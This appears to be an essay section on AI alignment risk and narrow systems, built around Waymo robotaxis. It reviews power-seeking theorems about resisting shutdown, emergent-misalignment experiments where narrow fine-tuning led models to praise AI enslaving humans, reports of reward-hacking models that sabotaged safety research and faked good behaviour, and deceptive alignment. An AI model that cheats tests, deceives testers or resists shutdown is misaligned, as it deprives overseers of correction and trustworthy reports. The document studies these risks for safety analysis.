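Varied training makes the intended goal easier to learn, as the coin experiments show, but according to Hubinger and colleagues' model it also makes a learned planner more likely. A developer who broadens the training data to make a car more reliable may therefore get a system that plans more and has goals closer to the intended ones.

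### Power as a means to other goals

The fifth step is most serious if almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across many possible reward functions.

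A hypothetical agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If every state is equally likely to be the best one, staying on is optimal for 90 percent of possible goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the expected reward is 0.5 for being switched off and 0.9 for staying on and choosing the best of the nine. Turner and colleagues prove that the same tendency occurs in any environment with certain symmetries, which often exist where something can shut down or destroy the agent.

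The proof concerns optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left learned policies to future work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites later proofs that extend the result to some suboptimal policies and to agents that learn their own goals. The theorem also counts possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. Most importantly for driving, the example gives the agent an action that prevents the shutdown. A robotaxi would arrive more often if nobody could switch it off, but to prevent a shutdown it would have to represent being switched off and have some way to stop it.

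Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe conflates three claims. The weakest is that power would help achieve many goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents will pursue power. The strongest is that they'll pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

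Thorstad also argues that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. A car that gave slightly too much weight to punctuality would also be misaligned, but it would crash more often rather than seek power. He argues that known cases of goal misgeneralisation fall far short of the degree needed for catastrophe, and that many involve very simple systems. This is a fair criticism of treating CoinRun as a small-scale model of an AI takeover.

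His evidence about language models is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused, giving good moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the objection, but it is poor evidence of what a system would do after extensive training that rewards results, because a system can identify what people object to without being motivated to avoid it.

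*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between these two. It proves that power is useful for a wide range of goals under several definitions, but also that its usefulness is not enough to rank all of an agent's options. It argues that these results predict behaviour better when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, the theorems are little help in predicting what a robotaxi will do, since its options are all paths along a road, and more help with a very capable agent that has access to many of the world's computers.

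### When narrow training changes a general model

The experiments so far involve systems that know little outside their task. A product built from a general model carries another risk. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 and named it *emergent misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The training contained nothing about people, politics or AI. Afterwards the model sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and praised dictators.

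The altered model gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions the team selected, and about 6 percent of the time on a larger set fixed in advance. The original model almost never did. In a control experiment, the code was just as insecure, but the user had requested it for a computer security class, and the model showed no such change. The insecure code alone therefore did not cause the change, and the model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention to deceive.

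Other teams soon reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, including models with as few as half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI found internal features that correspond to different characters in the training text. A "toxic persona" feature became more active in the misaligned models, and strengthening or weakening it made misaligned answers more or less common. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment. On this explanation, training shifts a model towards a generally bad character more easily than it teaches one isolated bad habit.

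In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar effect from more realistic training. A model that learned to cheat on programming tests also became more likely to sabotage safety research and to fake good behaviour. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

This matters for narrow products because adapting a general model to one job changes the whole model. A driving company might train a general model on recordings that include tailgating and rolling through stop signs. Researchers don't know whether such data would make the model worse at anything besides driving. It could have the same effect as the insecure code, or the model might treat it as ordinary human carelessness. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on reckless driving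 and another on careful driving, then asking both about unrelated subjects.

A small network distilled from a general model is harder to assess. Its small size does not guarantee that it is safe, since models with only half a billion parameters have shown a bad character, but those were language models that could express it in words. A network that outputs only paths might have lost everything the general model had learned about deception, or retained traces that no driving test would reveal.

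A 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues makes the second possibility harder to dismiss. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a student, another copy of the same original model, on those lists, and it also preferred owls. The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models. Waymo trains its student driver to reproduce a teacher's outputs, but its public descriptions do not show whether the two came from the same original model, or whether such traits could pass through driving data.

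### The car and the models behind it

The features of goal-directedness apply very differently to the car and to the AI systems a company may use to build it. The last column describes one such system, a general model that works on driving software as an agent.

| Feature | Driving system in the car | General model giving hints | Agent writing driving software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time span | Seconds for a path, minutes for a trip | One answer | Hours or days |
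| Range of means | Steering, braking, accelerating, signalling | Hints about a scene | Code, tests and any tools it can reach |
| Model of itself | Its position and effect on nearby traffic | Wide knowledge of AI systems, including how people shut them down | The same, with records of its own work |
| Persistence | Until the trip ends | Until the answer ends | Until the surrounding software stops it |

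The car plans by choosing actions for their predicted outcomes, so the fourth step holds for it in a weak sense. Reinforcement learning could also give it aims that its developers didn't intend, such as making progress at the expense of caution. But its training does little to encourage aims that extend beyond the trip. Ngo warns that a system's goals can grow in scale when it encounters a larger world, as human ambitions have. That requires concepts of the larger world, and a network that handles only driving has few of them.

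The general model has those concepts, but in Waymo's design it can only offer hints. The software-writing agent has the concepts and can act on them, so the fifth step applies most strongly to it. Market pressure favours such agents, and a company could use them without making its cars more goal-directed.

After a self-driving car crashes, the company can stop the fleet, find the fault and change the software, and the cars do nothing to prevent this. When Waymo halted freeway trips, its cars stayed off the freeways. Alignment researchers worry about losing control of a system that would work against such correction, for example by hiding its mistakes from testers or disabling its off switch.

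Severe harm does not require a dangerous goal. A faulty update could make thousands of cars fail on the same morning and kill many people. Hubinger and colleagues describe a different risk, *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during training because this serves some other aim. Such a system would have an excellent test record, so crash statistics would be little help in detecting it. If such an agent wrote part of a car's software, the company would have to look for the problem in the code and in the agent's own behaviour before releasing the update.

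## Ways to stay narrow: limits, checks, human help and non-agentic designs, 2017 to 2026

If most of the alignment risk lies in general models and the agents built from them, a company can try to use narrow systems instead. It can limit where a narrow system works, check its actions against fixed rules, or let it ask people for help. Some researchers accept that a reliable system may need broad knowledge, and try to build one that has no goals.

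### Limiting where the car drives

Waymo's permitted domain in California is already wide. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) includes every type of road, every speed limit, all hours of the day, and all rain and fog. The only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the road.

The main limit is on where the cars may drive, and regulators have expanded that area in stages. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), Waymo's area in 2022 was San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. Parts of Los Angeles followed in 2024 and San José in 2025, and in August 2026 the commission approved service in more of Northern and Southern California. Other companies have had much tighter limits. WeRide's cars could drive only in the daytime, at up to 50 mph, in two cities, according to a permit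 list from the California Department of Motor Vehicles.

A map boundary strongly guarantees which conditions a car can face, because a car that can't leave the city will never have to drive over a mountain pass. Rules that the California DMV proposed in 2025 would require manufacturers to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside the approved domain.

Inside the boundary, the guarantee is much weaker. The California DMV rules require at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain. By the rule of three, driving 50,000 miles without a failure rules out only failure rates above one per 17,000 miles. If a car encounters a rare event every 10,000 miles, as in the long-tail example, the test cars would encounter about five in 50,000 miles.

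Weather limits also depend on predicting where the bad conditions will be. After the flood incident of April 2026, Waymo tightened its weather limits, which made its cars less likely to encounter a flood but did not help any car that still encountered one. On May 20 another unoccupied car drove onto a flooded road, and Waymo halted service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

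This method makes the service less available. A taxi company can stop work during a storm, or keep its cars off freeways as Waymo now does, because its customers have other ways to travel. These limits are harder to accept if a city comes to depend on the cars.

### Fixed safety rules

Engineers can also restrict how a car drives, as with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argued that counting miles could never show that a car was safe enough. They put the human record at one death per million hours of driving and thought society would expect machines to do a thousand times better. That would be one death per billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and any change to the planning software would restart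 the count. By the rule of three, even a record with no deaths would need to be three times as long.

They wanted rules that a car could provably follow. No rule can prevent every crash, since a car with traffic on all sides can't stop the others from hitting it. RSS aims instead to ensure that the car never *causes* a crash. It turns five principles into mathematics:

1. Don't hit the vehicle in front.
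2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something other drivers give, not something to take.
4. Take care where visibility is poor.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

For the first principle, the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction is

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*B*),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to *a* before it responds, and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*.

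Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 and *B* is 8. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it responds. It is then doing 21 m/s and needs another 21²/8, or 55.1, metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16, or 25, metres. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, roughly two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

The proof that this gap is enough works by induction. The car starts at a safe distance. If the gap becomes too small, the car must, after its response time, brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula allows for this, so the car can't hit the one in front, and the same argument applies from its new position. In heavy traffic, the car calculates a limit for each vehicle around it and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for forward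 and backward distances with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof.

The guarantee depends on the values people choose. If the car in front brakes harder than 8 m/s², the proof no longer applies. If engineers instead assumed that car could stop instantly, the safe gap would grow to about 65 metres, and a full lane of five-metre cars at this speed would carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors wanted regulators to set such values.

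The guarantee also depends on correct perception. Suppose the car in front is stationary, but the sensors measure its speed as 20 m/s. The rear car follows the rule exactly using that wrong speed, so it keeps a gap of 40 metres when it needs 65. If it reacts as slowly and brakes as gently as the rule allows, it hits the stationary car at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h.

Mobileye used separate sensing systems that each detect every object. Suppose each of two systems makes a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 30,000. If their mistakes are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours, and engineers can measure each system's rate with a manageable amount of data. But if one mistake in 1,000 has a cause that affects both systems, such as heavy spray, they fail together about once in 30 million hours, roughly 30 times as often.

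RSS prevents a large class of collisions without any broad understanding, because its formula works regardless of why the driver in front brakes. But it does not interpret the scene. To apply the third principle, the software has to determine who has right of way, and a police officer can change that with a gesture. Waymo's validation layer has the same difficulty.

### Asking people

Every large robotaxi company has a way for its cars to request help from people. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about this practice. The next day, Waymo's safety chief told a Senate hearing that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

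In its reply to Markey, Waymo said that its remote staff do not watch the cars or drive them. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to whichever qualified person is free. That person might answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle, usually within seconds. The car keeps driving while it waits and may reject the advice. Waymo reports that its cars resolve most of their questions before anyone answers.

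Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, similarly says that if nobody responds, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

The companies disclose little about how much help their cars need. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to say how often staff intervene. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which sets only a loose upper limit on how often they could help. Seventy staff on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week. If every answer took 30 seconds and nobody was ever idle,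 staff could answer one question about every three miles, though the true rate could be a hundredth of that.

Waymo argues that the number of requests for human help is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, partly because a car may ask even when it could proceed alone. But the number matters a great deal in judging whether a specialised system is enough. A car that needs an answer only once every 10,000 miles handles nearly everything itself, but at once every ten miles it relies on a person's general intelligence several times a day.

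Markey's office also criticises the transmission delay, which Waymo puts at about 150 milliseconds each way for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. The delay would matter a lot if staff were steering, but it matters less when they advise a car that handles its own braking. The scene can still change while they are looking at it.

Bad advice is a more serious problem. *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board that a Waymo car passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. All the companies say their cars would reject dangerous advice, but a car must first recognise that the advice is wrong. It may have requested help because it didn't understand the scene.

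### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that a car would sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

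The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo told regulators that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the requests began to rise far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Waymo's figure of 1,593 is a count of stops, though reports of the event often mention 1,500 stalled cars. Only 829 of its cars were in the affected area at any point during the peak, and some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

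Even so, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. A city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that some robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff who dealt with each car separately might not have been able to clear the jam.

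A small staff can support a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs a person 1 percent of the time. On average 30 cars need help at once, and if their problems are unrelated, the number will hardly ever pass 50, so 70 staff are more than enough. Now suppose a blackout makes 800 of the cars need help 20 percent of the time. The average rises to 182, and the queue grows until the cars block the streets. A company could hire enough people for the worst day, but most of them would have nothing to do on other days.

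The self-driving expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the queue, since the cars could cross dark junctions and usually did. But their requests for help also reveal a gap in their world knowledge. A person who has passed three dark signals concludes that the power is out and isn't puzzled by the fourth. Waymo has since built a system that marks a region as having a blackout, so that its cars send fewer requests. This supplies the missing knowledge from outside, and it works for blackouts because Waymo has now experienced one. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

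### Recognising what is new

A safe stop or a call for help is useful only if the car notices that something is wrong. Suppose a car meets a new kind of situation once every 1,000 miles and detects 99 percent of them, so that it misses one every 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would meet 4,000 new situations and miss 40. Most of those would probably be harmless, but an average driver in Waymo's benchmark has an injury crash once every 265,000 miles, so the harmful share has to be small for the fleet to be as safe.

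A more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. Suppose a car checks the scene once a second while averaging 20 mph. That is 180 checks per mile, or 180,000 for every new situation. If one check in 1,000 raises a false alarm, there are about 180 false alarms for each real one. The whole fleet would raise 720,000 false alarms a week, and each of 70 remote staff would receive about one a minute.

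A common type of detector learns what ordinary scenes look like and flags those that seem improbable, but it can miss unfamiliar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had learned from. Another method trains several networks separately and treats disagreement between them as a warning, but networks that learned from the same data can all be confidently wrong.

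Whether detection needs a broad world model depends on what is new. An elephant in the road looks unlike anything in the training data, and a specialised detector could flag it without any information about elephants. When police slow the traffic on a freeway, the cars, lanes and open road ahead all look familiar, and only the meaning of the scene is unusual. KataGo had the same problem when it estimated a 99 percent chance of winning a game it was about to lose.

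A car could still get a warning from its own predictions. If it predicts that drivers will overtake a slow police car and none of them do, its model of the traffic has failed, and it can drive more cautiously without identifying the cause. This requires a good model of how people drive but no knowledge of police work. However, the evidence may arrive only after the car has committed to a maneuver, or not at all if there are no other drivers nearby.

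The cars that drove into floodwater and past school buses had detected something and slowed or stopped, but then carried on. A detector therefore also has to be able to overrule the planner, and the company has to accept the unnecessary stops this causes.

### General knowledge without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a *Scientist AI* that would understand the world broadly but have no goals in it. They accept something like the second and third steps of the five-step argument and try to avoid the fourth. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

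The design's world model proposes theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. Its inference machine then answers questions by combining the theories according to their probabilities. Developers would train the system to explain and predict rather than to imitate people or win their approval, because Bengio and colleagues think training for imitation or approval can give a system goals of its own.

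Considering several theories at once makes the system more cautious. Suppose a man beside the road raises his hand. There is a 60 percent chance that he is greeting a friend, in which case driving on carries a 0.01 percent risk of a collision. There is a 40 percent chance that he is warning traffic to stop, in which case the risk is 5 percent. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would put the risk at 0.01 percent. Weighting both theories by their probability gives about 2 percent, which is far too high to drive on.

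Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for systems that do act. Before an agent carries out an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough. This improves on Karnofsky's tool AI in that no person has to approve each action. But the guardrail must model the situation at least as well as the agent does, and quickly enough to be useful, which for a car means within a fraction of a second. Somebody also has to define harm, because a guardrail that checked only for collisions would have let Waymo's cars go on blocking the ambulance.

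The larger doubt is whether the system would stay free of goals once people started using it. A program could repeatedly query it for the action most likely to produce some result, and carry out each answer. Together they would form an agent, much like the bounded service that passes notes to its next call. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger, but their design can't remove it, because the danger depends on who controls access to the system. It also hasn't been shown that a Scientist AI can match the abilities of conventionally trained models.

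### Proofs about what a system will do

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would allow a system to have goals but demand evidence about its behaviour. Their framework has three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
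- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish that the probability of harm is below some limit, since certainty is often impossible.

RSS is a small example of the same idea. Its world model consists of equations for moving cars, its specification is that the car never causes a collision, and its proof is the argument by induction. It works because a few numbers describe two cars in a lane very well. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to do the same for far more complicated systems, partly by using AI to help write the models and the proofs.

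Unlike a test record, a proof of this kind covers every situation in the model, including those that have never occurred. It also protects against a system that behaves well only during tests, because the proof doesn't rely on the system's past behaviour.

The model is the difficult part. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that a proof applies to symbols rather than to the world, and that nobody can describe or measure the physical world accurately enough for strong guarantees about what an AI system will do to it. Driving supports this objection, because a car could be proved safe in a street model that leaves out police officers and still drive into the motorcade. Automated theorem proving has improved very quickly since 2024, which makes verification much easier, but a better prover can't detect what people left out of the model. The framework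 therefore requires the broad world model of the second step, and people must be able to inspect it.

### Permitting only narrow AI

Some people want governments to require narrowness. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger lies in systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. He would stop companies from building systems that have all three traits, but allow powerful tools that lack at least one. His rule would allow a robotaxi, which is autonomous but not general. His proposals include capping the computation used to train a model at 10²⁷ operations, limiting how fast the model runs, and imposing strict legal liability for the most dangerous combinations.

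In October 2025 his institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further that November with a draft international agreement that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By common estimates, training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 20 times that many.

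Limits on computation are attractive because officials can count chips and measure electricity, while there is no agreed measure of generality. But computation is a poor substitute for what the proposals are meant to control. A very large weather model could exceed a limit without being dangerous, and better training methods let developers build general systems with less computation each year. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit, which would restrict more harmless systems each time.

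Under a rule based on use rather than size, a company could license a general model as a translator or an adviser, and a customer could then turn it into an agent with a short program. Gwern's argument about competition also applies. If agents are more profitable than tools, companies and countries will be tempted to cheat, and a ban in one country could move the work elsewhere. Supporters reply that this is a reason for an international agreement, and that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

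A further objection is that a narrow product can be built with general technology. Waymo's cars only drive, but the company developed their software using Gemini and Genie 3. A strict limit on training would still allow the cars but would block new general models of that kind. If those models make the cars safer in rare situations, more people would die on the road under the limit, and its supporters would have to show that it prevents a greater danger. If specialised training works just as well, the limit would do little harm. Waymo has not published a comparison of the two approaches that would settle the question.
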